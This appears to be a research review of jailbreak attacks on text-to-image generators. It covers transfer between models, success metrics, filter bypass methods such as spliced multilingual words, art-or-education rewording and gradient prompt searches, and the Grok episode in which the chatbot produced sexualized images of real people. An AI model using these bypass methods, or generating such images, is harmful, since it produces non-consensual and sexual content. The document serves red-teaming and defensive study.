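# Adversarial prompts against text-to-image models: how well they transfer between models and how harmful the resulting images are

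## How a guarded image generator works, and what it means for a prompt to transfer

A text-to-image model, or generator, turns a written description (the prompt) into an image. The technology reached the general public in 2022, when OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion appeared within a few months of one another. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney ran only on their owners' servers. Stable Diffusion's developers published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run, study and alter it.

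Image generators can produce sexual, violent and hateful images, and the companies that offer them add safeguards to prevent this. An adversarial prompt is built to pass the safeguards and still yield a prohibited image. Researchers call a successful use of one a jailbreak. They look for such prompts to find weaknesses before others do, a practice known as red teaming. Their results leave open whether a prompt found on one model also works on others, which is called transfer, and whether the images that pass the safeguards are actually harmful. Both questions depend on what the system does between receiving a prompt and returning an image.

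### From prompt to image

The first component is usually a prompt filter, which checks only the text. *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark by Jin, Weng and colleagues for attacks on image generators, compares four kinds of filter: keyword lists, small text classifiers, commercial moderation services and large language models. A keyword list took about a millisecond per prompt and the small classifiers took 17 to 31 milliseconds, while Llama-Guard-3, a language model built for moderation, took well over a second. Even a slow filter saves money when it blocks a request, because the service doesn't have to generate the image.

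A prompt that passes goes to the text encoder, which converts it into vectors, lists of numbers that the rest of the generator can use. The two most common encoders are CLIP and T5. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give a text and the images it describes similar vectors. Google trained T5 on text alone, and it handles long sentences and complicated syntax better than CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL use CLIP, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine it with T5, according to *oboro* (2025), a technical report on another generator. In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) worked out from the source code of FLUX.1 that CLIP supplies one vector for the whole prompt and T5 supplies one for each token, a word or piece of a word.

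Developers rarely train these encoders themselves. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used pretrained encoders and kept them frozen, or unchanged, while training the generator. Two generators with quite different image networks can therefore contain the same text encoder, and a prompt that exploits a quirk of that encoder may work on both. However, models in the same family can use different encoders. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, a different version of CLIP from the one in 1.5.

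Next comes the denoising network, which makes the picture. During training, developers add random noise to images and the network learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To generate, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, with the text vectors steering the result. In Stable Diffusion, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out, the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

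ε̃ = ε(z, ∅, t) + α [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)]

Here z is the noisy image at step t, c is the encoded prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt, and α is a number above 1 that sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replace the older convolutional network with a transformer and predict a direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. They still start from random noise, so the same prompt can give a harmless picture on one attempt and a harmful one on the next, which complicates every measurement of success.

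All this takes place in the latent space, a compressed form of the image. FLUX.1 shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image becomes a 128-by-128 grid with 16 numbers at each point. An image decoder expands the finished grid into pixels. The last component, the image checker, classifies the picture and withholds it from the user if the result is unsafe.

Some generators produce the image differently between the input and output checks. OpenAI (2025) built the one in GPT-4o as an autoregressive model, which produces an image piece by piece and predicts each piece from those before it. The input and output are still checked, and the chat model that receives the request can also decline to start the image tool. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a later product. A language model compares each request with the company's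 policies, then a separate safety model checks the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released five months earlier, relied on safety classifiers for the first of these checks, as OpenAI explained at the time. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reported that version 2.6 followed in November 2026, so tests of the same prompt on "ChatGPT" in April and December of that year were tests of different systems.

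### Concept erasure

Filters on the prompt or the finished image leave the generator able to draw anything. Concept erasure changes the generator's weights, or the way it samples, so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) gives the usual argument that protection should act on the generative process because prompt filters can fail when someone changes the wording. Anyone who downloads an open model can also delete a separate filter from the code, whereas an edit to the weights is part of the model file.

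One way to erase a concept is to train the model further. Erased Stable Diffusion does this with negative guidance, which reverses the steering described above so that the model learns to move away from the concept when the prompt asks for it. Concept Ablation trains the model to produce something generic in place of the target concept. Forget-Me-Not suppresses the target's links in attention, the mechanism that connects parts of the prompt to parts of the picture.

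The alternative is to calculate new weights directly. In the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion, each part of the image produces a "query", and two matrices turn the text vectors into "keys" and "values". The better a query fits a key, the more of the matching value enters the image. Unified Concept Editing recomputes these matrices in a single least-squares calculation, meant to give the target's text vector a harmless output while changing the outputs for other concepts as little as possible. MACE, a related method, handles up to 100 concepts, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

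The same survey warns that fine-tuning can overfit and damage the model's other abilities. Direct edits are quick, but *CRCE* (2025), which proposes a fine-tuning method, notes that they often distort neighbouring concepts or fail to separate ones that the model has learned together. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) further classifies the methods by the level of the model at which they intervene and the semantic scope of what they remove.

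When a prompt asks for a concept that has been erased from a model, the model returns an image without that concept instead of refusing. If no filter is attached, every prompt produces an image, so counting jailbreaks requires inspecting the images to see whether the erasure worked.

### The system as a function

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write a guarded generator as one function T. Let x be the prompt, F the prompt filter, G the generator and H the image checker, where F and H equal 1 if they block and 0 if they allow. Li and colleagues leave the random starting noise out of their notation. With the noise written in as s, the function has three cases:

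- T(x, s) = refusal, if F(x) = 1
- T(x, s) = refusal, if F(x) = 0 and H(G(x, s)) = 1
- T(x, s) = G(x, s), if F(x) = 0 and H(G(x, s)) = 0

The generator G includes the text encoder, the denoising network and the decoder, and any concept erasure is a change to G. (Jin and colleagues use the opposite convention, with 1 for "allowed".) A refusal looks the same whichever check caused it, unless the service explains it. The filter F and the generator G process the same text separately, usually with different encoders. A change of wording can therefore lower the filter's estimate of risk while leaving the generated image much the same, and adversarial prompts exploit this mismatch.

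When does an attack count as a success? JailbreakDiffBench sets five conditions for an adversarial prompt derived from a prohibited request:

1. The prompt passes the prompt filter.
2. The generator produces an image with prohibited content.
3. The image passes the image checker.
4. A judge finds the image harmful.
5. The image matches the original request.

The requirements for prohibited content and for a harmful verdict are separate because the classifier, language model or person judging the image can err. The requirement for a match excludes prohibited images that the attacker got by accident. If an attacker wants a scene of violence and the service returns a nude, the safeguards have failed, but the attack has not produced the intended image.

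Jin and colleagues apply a looser standard than the full definition in their results. Their attack success rate counts prompts that pass all safeguards and produce harmful content, whether or not the image matches the request. They score that match separately.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much of the system the attacker can access, and the labels for levels of access are easiest to compare by what the attacker gets back from each attempt.

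| Access to the target | Weights and gradients | Images that pass | Images that the safeguards flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gray-box | No | Yes | Yes |
| Black-box | No | Yes | No |
| Zero-query | No | Only once the prompts are final | No |

A gradient shows how a small change to the input would change the output. A white-box attacker can use it to compute which change to a prompt brings the result closer to a target image or concept, while other attackers have to guess and test.

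The gray-box category comes from *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model to write adversarial prompts. It fits an open model with a filter attached. The attacker cannot look inside the system but gets the generated image even when the filter flags it, and so can see how harmful the image was after a failed attempt. A black-box attacker who gets a refusal learns only that something triggered it.

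Researchers use "black-box" inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues include attackers who query a service repeatedly and learn from its responses. Wang and colleagues limit their black-box attacker to prompts prepared elsewhere. Li and colleagues separate the two cases and note that repeated queries cost money and expose the attacker to monitoring. In the second case, called zero-query, the attacker builds every prompt before contacting the target, usually on a surrogate, a model the attacker can use freely in the target's place.

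An access label therefore means little unless it is clear which model it refers to. For example, an attacker can use the gradients of Stable Diffusion on their own computer to craft prompts, then send the finished prompts to a commercial service. This attack is white-box for Stable Diffusion, the surrogate, and zero-query for the service, so its success on the service depends entirely on whether the prompts transfer.

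### Three kinds of transfer

An attacker can reuse a prompt on another generator behind the same filter. The filter's decision stays the same because it depends only on the text, so any change in success comes from the new generator or from the image checker's response to its pictures. The prompt should transfer more easily if both generators use the same text encoder.

A prompt can also transfer to another filter in front of the same generator. The pictures would be the same, so transfer depends on whether the new filter lets the prompt through. A prompt tuned to get past a small classifier may fail against a language model that evaluates the whole sentence.

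Transferring a prompt to an unknown service changes every component at once, which makes this case the hardest to interpret, though it matters most in practice. A refusal may come from a check on the prompt or a check on the image. A harmless image may mean that the developers erased the concept from the generator, that the service rewrote the prompt, or that this generator draws the same words differently. Results are easier to interpret when some of the components are known. Wang and colleagues tested three commercial services with undisclosed filters, but two of them offered versions of FLUX.1, so the generator was known. Li and colleagues combined two filters with three generators to get six complete systems, so readers can see the effect of changing one component while the other stays fixed. They then added a commercial service whose safeguards they did not know.

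Researchers often present such results as a transfer matrix. In the invented example below, each row is the source model for 100 prompts, each column is the model a researcher tested them on, and each cell gives the share that succeeded.

| Source of the prompts | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on A | 60% | 45% | 10% |
| Built on B | 30% | 50% | 8% |
| Built on C | 25% | 20% | 40% |
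| Unaltered requests | 6% | 12% | 9% |

The diagonal (60, 50, 40) shows how well prompts work on the model they were built on, so it doesn't measure transfer. In the top row, prompts built on A stay mostly effective on B but lose nearly all their effectiveness on C. Transfer can be asymmetric, as prompts built on A work better on B than prompts built on B work on A.

An attacker with access to model C succeeds 40% of the time, as C's cell on the diagonal shows, but C looks robust when tested only with prompts developed on other models. It resists prompts from A and B because it differs from those models, and that difference gives it little protection against other attacks.

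The bottom row shows how often plain requests succeed with no attack applied, and the matrix can mislead without it. Plain requests already succeed on C 9% of the time, so the 10% that A's prompts achieve there is hardly evidence of transfer. On B, A's prompts succeed 45% of the time against a baseline of 12%, which clearly is evidence of transfer.

The transfer rate also depends on the denominator. Of the 100 prompts built on A, 60 work on A and 45 work on B. Suppose 40 work on both. One paper might count all 100 prompts and report a transfer rate of 45%. Another might count only the 60 that worked on A and report 40 out of 60, or 67%. Both figures are correct, but they are not comparable.

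### Counting successes

The cells of a matrix also depend on what counts as success, and here papers vary more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

The bypass rate is the share of prompts that get past the safeguards under test. Jin and colleagues count prompts that pass both the prompt filter and the image checker, while Li and colleagues count those that pass the prompt filter, because their six test systems have no image checker. Neither rate takes account of what the picture shows.

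The attack success rate counts a prompt only if it passes and a harm detector, which is a classifier or multimodal model, labels the resulting image harmful. Jin and colleagues also give a version in which people check the images, because the detectors make mistakes.

Image generation starts from random noise, so an attack's success rate can depend on the number of attempts. Li and colleagues report success rates with one image per prompt and with four, where one harmful image among the four counts as a success. If every prompt has a 20% chance of producing a harmful image on each attempt, the rate is 20% with one image and 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, with four. If instead a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. The difference between the two rates is a rough sign of how much an attack depends on luck. A patient attacker would care about the rate with four, but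 one who pays for each image or risks a ban would care more about the rate with one.

Wang and colleagues use the toxic bypass rate, which replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score and a threshold. For N prompts with one image each,

toxic bypass rate = (1/N) × the number of prompts that pass the safeguards and have R(y) > τ

where R(y) is the harm score of image y, averaged over up to three detectors, and τ is the threshold. A higher τ demands more blatant images and can only lower the rate. Two toxic bypass rates are comparable only if they share both the detectors and the threshold.

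These measures can differ widely. Suppose a researcher requests one image for each of 100 prompts. The prompt filter passes 80 prompts, the image checker blocks 10 of the resulting images, and 70 reach the user. The judge finds 20 of those 70 harmful, and 14 of the 20 match the original request. Twelve of the 70 score above the harm threshold. The researcher then generates three more images for each of the 80 prompts that passed the filter, and 15 more prompts yield at least one harmful image that the checker misses.

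| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Bypass rate, prompt filter only | 80% |
| Bypass rate, prompt filter and image checker | 70% |
| Attack success rate, four images per prompt | 35% |
| Attack success rate, one image per prompt | 20% |
| All five JailbreakDiffBench conditions, one image per prompt | 14% |
| Toxic bypass rate, one image per prompt | 12% |

The same experiment can be reported with a headline figure of 80% or 12%. Anyone comparing one attack reported the first way with another reported the second way would get the ranking badly wrong.

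OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports each outcome separately. On a fixed set of prompts that OpenAI designed to elicit violations, one of the two models produced a safe image for 77.0%, its safeguards blocked 21.9%, and an unsafe image would have reached the user for 1.09%. The bypass rate is about 78% if every delivered image counts as a bypass, while the attack success rate is about 1% if only unsafe images count as successes.

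## Prompts written by hand, from the first filters of 2022 to today's services

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with a filter that checked generated images, but did not document what the filter blocked. The code was public, but the developers had stored the prohibited concepts as vectors instead of words. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered the list and found that it covered only sexual content.

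The checker uses CLIP to turn each finished image into a vector v. It compares v with 17 stored vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, and blacks out the image if

cos(v, cᵢ) > τᵢ for at least one i

where τᵢ is the threshold for concept i. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Three further "special care" vectors lower the thresholds, which makes the check stricter, whenever an image comes close to one of them.

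Words can't be read directly from CLIP vectors, but anyone can encode a guess and compare it with a stored vector. Rando and colleagues did this with a long list of candidate words, much as an attacker recovers a weak password. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three "special care" concepts were depictions of children. None covered violence or gore, so plain requests for violent images went through.

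That gap matters for later studies because researchers still test attacks on this checker, and a violent prompt that gets past it hasn't bypassed any safeguard against violence.

Sexual images took slightly more work. Adding unrelated detail to a scene was often enough, because the image's vector then also reflects that detail and is less similar to the stored concept. One prompt of this kind evaded the checker about half the time. The checker also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in swimwear, but none when the same scene showed Joe Biden or an unnamed man or woman.

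The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the list to spare users the explicit words. The researchers thought this was a fair reason but not a good enough one, because people building applications on Stable Diffusion couldn't see that they needed a separate filter for violence.

### Invented words

A keyword list blocks only the words on it. Two studies from the summer of 2022 found that image generators also respond to words that no list would contain.

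DALL-E 2 was poor at drawing text and usually produced gibberish when a prompt called for subtitles. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, typed some of that gibberish back in as a prompt. One phrase reliably produced pictures of birds, and another produced insects in about half the images. They warned that such strings might get past prompt filters, though they admitted that dependable ones were hard to find. They guessed that the strings exploit CLIP's text encoder. If so, the strings might fail on Google's Imagen, which processes prompts with a language model instead, but they left that question open.

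Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offered a more ordinary explanation for the bird phrase. The phrase's first tokens also begin the Latin names of two bird families. On this view, DALL-E 2 has learned what fragments of real words tend to depict, so an unfamiliar word made from those fragments produces images of the same things without any secret language.

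Millière used this to build new words by joining parts of the words for the same thing in several European languages. These mean little to a human reader, but DALL-E 2 drew the intended animal or object fairly consistently. A second method, which used words with a general resemblance to Latin species names or medicine names, gave much less control. All the tests used harmless subjects, so they show that a keyword list can miss a concept, but not that a service would deliver a prohibited image.

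Millière found that many of the words also worked on DALL-E mini, a smaller generator with a different design, training data and way of splitting text. He pointed to the training data as the reason, since a shared text encoder can't explain the result. Developers collect captioned images from the web, where captions come in many languages, so separately trained models can learn the same associations between word fragments and pictures.

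The words did not transfer consistently, however. One that produced butterflies on DALL-E 2 produced mushrooms on DALL-E mini, while a different blend of the same source words produced butterflies on both. Words for birds and lizards produced houses on DALL-E mini. Millière found no words that worked on DALL-E mini, the smaller model, but failed on DALL-E 2. Larger models might therefore be more vulnerable because they have learned more of these associations. The evidence is a handful of examples on two models, without success rates.

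### From a curiosity to an attack

Four years later, *MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into an automated black-box attack. The program finds the words in a request that would trigger a filter, collects their translations in dozens of languages and splices these together letter by letter. It then generates images, scores them with a harm detector and adjusts the splices to raise the score.

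Ye and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three prompt filters. Of the prompts for sexual content, 100% passed a keyword list, 82% passed Latent Guard, which compares a prompt with prohibited concepts in a learned vector space, and 70% passed a small text classifier. For violence, the corresponding rates were 100%, 80% and 98%.

They also measured success on the unedited model and on nine versions with concept erasure. The table gives a selection. SafeGen edits the layers that relate parts of an image to one another, and PromptGuard adds learned pseudo-words to every prompt.

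| Target | Sexual content, 1 attempt | Sexual content, 5 attempts | Violence, 1 attempt | Violence, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, unedited | 56% | 96% | 42% | 72% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 62% | 74% | 42% | 74% |
| SafeGen | 38% | 76% | 49% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 24% | 34% | 28% | 64% |

The paper's headline figure of 90% for violence comes from five attempts against SafeGen, which was designed to block sexually explicit images, not violent ones. PromptGuard was the most effective defence against sexual content, where five attempts raised the success rate only to 34%. If every prompt had the same chance of success, the rate would have reached 75%, so a minority of the prompts must work repeatedly while most hardly ever do.

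Ye and colleagues report filter bypass and success against erasure separately, so their figures don't show how often a prompt would beat both together. They used only automatic detectors to judge harm, and the attack itself works by raising a detector's score, so some of its successes may be pictures that a detector flags and a person would not.

On commercial services, the attack succeeded 65% of the time against DALL-E 3 and 96% against Doubao, a Chinese assistant. The paper's better evidence of transfer comes from a test that used ordinary objects, such as dogs and cars, in place of prohibited content. Prompts built on Stable Diffusion produced the object within five attempts 74% to 98% of the time on three versions of the model from which the object had been erased. Because these versions all derive from Stable Diffusion, the test is easier than Millière's comparison of two unrelated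 models.

### Innocent-looking prompts from the public

A filter could catch invented words by rejecting anything outside the dictionary, though it would also reject proper names and misspellings. This wouldn't catch prompts written in ordinary words. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, ran a public competition for prompts that seem safe but produce unsafe images. Some entrants set out to trick the generator, and others came across failures they couldn't explain.

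In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 of them submitted something. Participants saw up to 12 images per prompt from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made each one. The organisers collected 1,518 pairs of prompt and image, over a third of them from one participant. More than half the visitors to the competition's website were in North America and almost none were in Africa.

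Fourteen professional raters then checked the entries, with five raters assigned to each pair. They often disagreed with the submitters, and how much they disagreed depended heavily on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Labelled by the participant | Labelled by at least 1 of 5 raters | Labelled by at least 3 of 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
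| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Participants reported 407 images with stereotypes, but a majority of raters saw a stereotype in only three of them. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people judge stereotypes from their own background and experience. The raters were also probably a less varied group than the participants. A success rate for stereotypes therefore depends almost entirely on who judges the images, whereas one for sexual images can reflect fairly wide agreement.

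The organisers ran a set of automatic classifiers over the same material. The classifiers mostly agreed with the human raters about images. The raters found about 70% of the images unsafe, and the classifiers missed roughly one in seven of those. They agreed less about prompts. The raters marked nearly half of the prompts as not clearly safe, and the classifiers passed about 69% of that group. Of the prompts that the raters flagged but the classifiers passed, 87% had produced an image that the raters considered unsafe. The raters apparently recognised a prompt's intent even when its wording was clean. But when raters and classifiers both considered a prompt safe, 64% of the images were still unsafe, so checking the text alone would not have been enough. These percentages describe images that participants had picked out as harmful, so they don't estimate how often ordinary prompts produce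 unsafe images.

The competition's published results don't show how well such prompts transfer between models, because Quaye and colleagues chose not to report results by model. They didn't want to draw attention to weaknesses in particular products, and the services could change during the competition.

### Rewording on current services

In April 2026, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues published results by model in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*. They wrote prompts by hand using five broad strategies, each of which presents a prohibited request as something legitimate, such as art or education. The prompts required no software or knowledge of the target. They report 150 attempts per strategy.

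| Model | Least successful strategy | Most successful strategy | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50% | 71% | 59% |
| Sora | 49% | 74% | 61% |
| Grok | 54% | 74% | 63% |
| Qwen | 51% | 69% | 58% |

The same strategy worked best on all four models. With 150 attempts, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the table gives no good reason to rank one model above another. It does suggest that services from four companies share the weakness despite their different safeguards. However, the researchers used various prompts within each strategy and don't report how individual prompts fared on different models, so the results show that the strategy transfers but not whether a given prompt does.

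The harm in these images is harder to establish. Mustafa and colleagues judged success with existing safety checkers and their own inspection, and they acknowledge that these judgments may not match a company's policy or other people's views. A service may permit nudity in a painting, for example. The results by model also lack a baseline of unaltered requests, so they don't show how much the rewording added.

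To compare hand-written prompts with automated attacks, the researchers used an older Stable Diffusion model and three checkers, including the one that Rando and colleagues had reverse-engineered in 2022. With four images per prompt, the hand-written strategies succeeded between 46% and 72% of the time, averaged across the checkers. Six automated attacks ranged from 25% to 87%, so a person with no tools can do better than some of the software, but not the best of it.

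The paper has some careless errors. Its text lists Stable Diffusion among the models tested and omits Grok, while its results by model include Grok and omit Stable Diffusion. Four of the 20 success rates don't correspond to a whole number of successes in 150 attempts. The printed averages for the hand-written strategies don't match the columns beside them, so the range of 46% to 72% comes from recalculated averages. These errors don't overturn the general result, but the exact percentages should be given little weight.

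### Do these prompts add to the harm?

Adversarial prompts may matter little if people can get the same images without them, either by running an unfiltered model at home or by using a service that accepts plain requests. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), the paper behind Erased Stable Diffusion, cites a tutorial on removing Stable Diffusion's safety checker that dates from August 2022, the month the model was released.

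Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became such a service at the end of 2025. Users of X, the social network xAI owns, could reply to a photograph and ask Grok's account to change it. Many asked it to undress the person shown, and the account posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for the *New York Times*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

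Other counts differ because they measured different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about three million sexualized images from a random sample of 20,000, including images of men and children and of people in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) put the share of images showing people in minimal clothing at 53%. Even by the lowest estimate, the scale of abuse was enormous, and users needed only plain requests to produce it.

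Regulators have been slower to reach conclusions. When the European Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026, it said the risks "seem to have materialised", according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). In early December, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) still treated the case as undecided. As of October 14, the British regulator Ofcom had an open inquiry and had not found a breach, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. The inquiry covers X but not xAI because the law limits Ofcom's powers over standalone chatbots, as MLex reported in *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026).

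The Grok case supports the objection in one respect. It was the largest known episode of this kind, and it involved no jailbreak, so a study of clever prompts would have missed it. Users also edited photographs of real people, whereas most research on adversarial prompts starts from text alone.

But the case also suggests that a service's safeguards matter even when unguarded tools are available elsewhere. Unfiltered models had been free to download for more than three years, and "nudifying" tools were easy to find. Marsh, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. Yet Grok's output rose about fourteenfold once people saw what it would do. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images aren't directly comparable,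 but Grok posted more than 40 times that number of sexualized images in nine days. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that no earlier tool had Grok's distribution, ease of use or place inside a large platform. X had 112 million monthly users in the European Union alone when the European Commission designated it a very large platform in 2023.

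Small obstacles also made a difference. On January 8, X restricted image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it barred users from asking Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothes. The account then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

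When a service refuses a plain request, the harm that adversarial prompts add depends on how many people will make the effort to get around the refusal. Few will splice words from several languages, but many could reword a sentence, and anyone can copy a prompt someone else has posted. None of these studies measured how many people do any of this. A copied prompt adds harm only if it still works for the next person, who may be using a different service or a newer version of the same one.

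## Gradient attacks on open models, and how far their prompts carry

Anyone with the weights of an open image generator can compute an adversarial prompt instead of writing one by hand. Four methods for doing this appeared in 2023 and 2024, all developed on Stable Diffusion: MMA-Diffusion, Prompting4Debugging, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell. Their reported success rates are out of date because both the open models and the commercial services have changed. The experiments are still useful for studying transfer because the researchers tested the same prompts on several models.

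### Searching for the right tokens

Because the denoising network receives only the text encoder's vectors, a string of tokens that means nothing to a reader can have much the same effect as a prohibited request. The attacks look for such a string by solving a problem of this general form:

minimise d(Φ(p), Φ*) over all prompts p of L tokens

Here Φ(p) is what the prompt p produces at a chosen point inside the model, either the text embedding (the encoder's vectors) or the noise that the denoising network predicts. Φ* is the value the attacker wants at that point, usually the one that the prohibited request produces, and d is a distance measure. An attack meant to evade a keyword list adds the condition that p contains no listed word.

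Gradients work well for quantities that vary smoothly, but prompts are made of discrete tokens. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. An attacker can easily compute an ideal vector for each position in the prompt, but that vector almost never belongs to a real token, and the nearest real token may have quite a different effect.

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient only to rank possible replacement tokens at each position, then tests a sample of the promising combinations and keeps the best. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) keeps an adjustable copy of the prompt as vectors that need not match real tokens. At each step, it rounds these vectors to the nearest real tokens, measures the error of the rounded prompt, and uses that error to adjust the unrounded vectors. UnlearnDiffAtk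 also rounds to real tokens.

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) mostly uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients, recombining and mutating candidate prompts over many generations. The paper compares this algorithm with a gradient method on the same objective and eight versions of Stable Diffusion. The genetic algorithm did better on all eight for violence, but the results for nudity were mixed. The objective seems to matter more to this family of attacks than the use of gradients.

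### What each attack matches

MMA-Diffusion looks for a prompt whose text embedding points in the same direction as that of the prohibited request. It needs the weights of the text encoder and targets a keyword list. (A separate part of the method alters an uploaded photograph so that the edited result gets past the image checker.)

Matching the embedding is less useful against concept erasure. If an erased model generates a harmless image from the embedding of a prohibited request, a prompt that reproduces that embedding perfectly will produce the same harmless image. The other three attacks therefore match something else.

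Prompting4Debugging uses two models, plain Stable Diffusion and a safeguarded version. It gives both the same noisy image z and looks for a prompt p that minimises

‖ε(z, c, t) − ε′(z, p, t)‖²

where ε is the plain model's noise prediction for the prohibited request c, and ε′ is the safeguarded model's prediction for p. If the two models would remove the same noise, they should end up with similar pictures.

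Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, the paper behind UnlearnDiffAtk, drop the plain model. They take a picture of the prohibited kind, add known noise n to it, and look for the prompt with which the erased model best predicts that noise:

minimise the average of ‖n − ε′(z, p, t)‖² over noise samples and steps

The attack is justified because a diffusion model can also act as a classifier. The smaller its error with a given prompt, the better that prompt describes the picture. By Bayes' rule, if all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a prompt given the picture is proportional to the exponential of minus that error. The exact probability also depends on every competing prompt, but Zhang, Jia and colleagues replace it with a bound that lets the search ignore them. With no second model to run, the attack took 26 minutes per prompt on one graphics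 card, compared with 35 for Prompting4Debugging.

Ring-A-Bell finds adversarial prompts without using an image generator. Hsu and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain a given concept, encode them, and average the differences to get a direction in the encoder's space that represents the concept. They add a multiple of this direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt, then search for tokens whose encoding is close to the sum.

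| Attack | What the prompt has to match | What the attacker needs | Safeguard it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | Text embedding of the prohibited request | Weights of the text encoder | Prompt filter (keyword list) |
| Prompting4Debugging | Noise the plain model predicts for the request | Weights of the plain and safeguarded models | Concept erasure |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Noise added to a prohibited picture | Weights of the erased model and one picture | Concept erasure |
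| Ring-A-Bell | Text embedding shifted towards the concept | A text encoder | Concept erasure |

The three attacks on erasure are not designed to evade a prompt filter. UnlearnDiffAtk adds a few tokens before the original request, and one version of Prompting4Debugging inserts them throughout it, so a keyword list would still catch any listed word in the request. In their survey of attacks, Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that attacks on erasure don't need to evade text filters because the models under test have none.

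### How much the optimisation adds

Chin and colleagues tested their attack on four safeguarded models. One, Erased Stable Diffusion, has edited weights. The other three keep the original weights and steer each sampling step away from unwanted concepts. Two of these were the Max and Strong settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses a built-in list of concepts. The third used a negative prompt, a list that the operator supplies.

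The test set included only requests that produced nudity on plain Stable Diffusion and a safe picture on the safeguarded model, so the success rate before the attack was zero by design. The attack succeeded on 67% of requests against Erased Stable Diffusion and on 41% to 55% against the other three models, with three images per prompt and the two versions of the attack combined. People checked the images that the detector flagged and judged at most 8% to be false alarms.

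Random tokens also worked surprisingly often. When Chin and colleagues scattered them through the request without any optimisation, 14% of requests succeeded on Erased Stable Diffusion and 18% to 23% on the other models. *To Generate or Not?* gave random words as many tries as UnlearnDiffAtk had optimisation steps. On Erased Stable Diffusion, 20% of unaltered requests for nudity succeeded, compared with 58% with random words added and 76% with UnlearnDiffAtk. Random words alone therefore produced two thirds of the attack's improvement, so the erasure evidently depended on particular phrasings of the concept.

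Ring-A-Bell never uses the target model, so its results on erased models are all transfer results. On Erased Stable Diffusion, its success rate for nudity was 36%, against 13% for the unaltered prompts. When Hsu and colleagues switched on Stable Diffusion's image checker, the rate fell to 9%. For violence, the checker only reduced the rate from 54% to 49%, which is expected because Rando and colleagues had found that it listed only sexual concepts.

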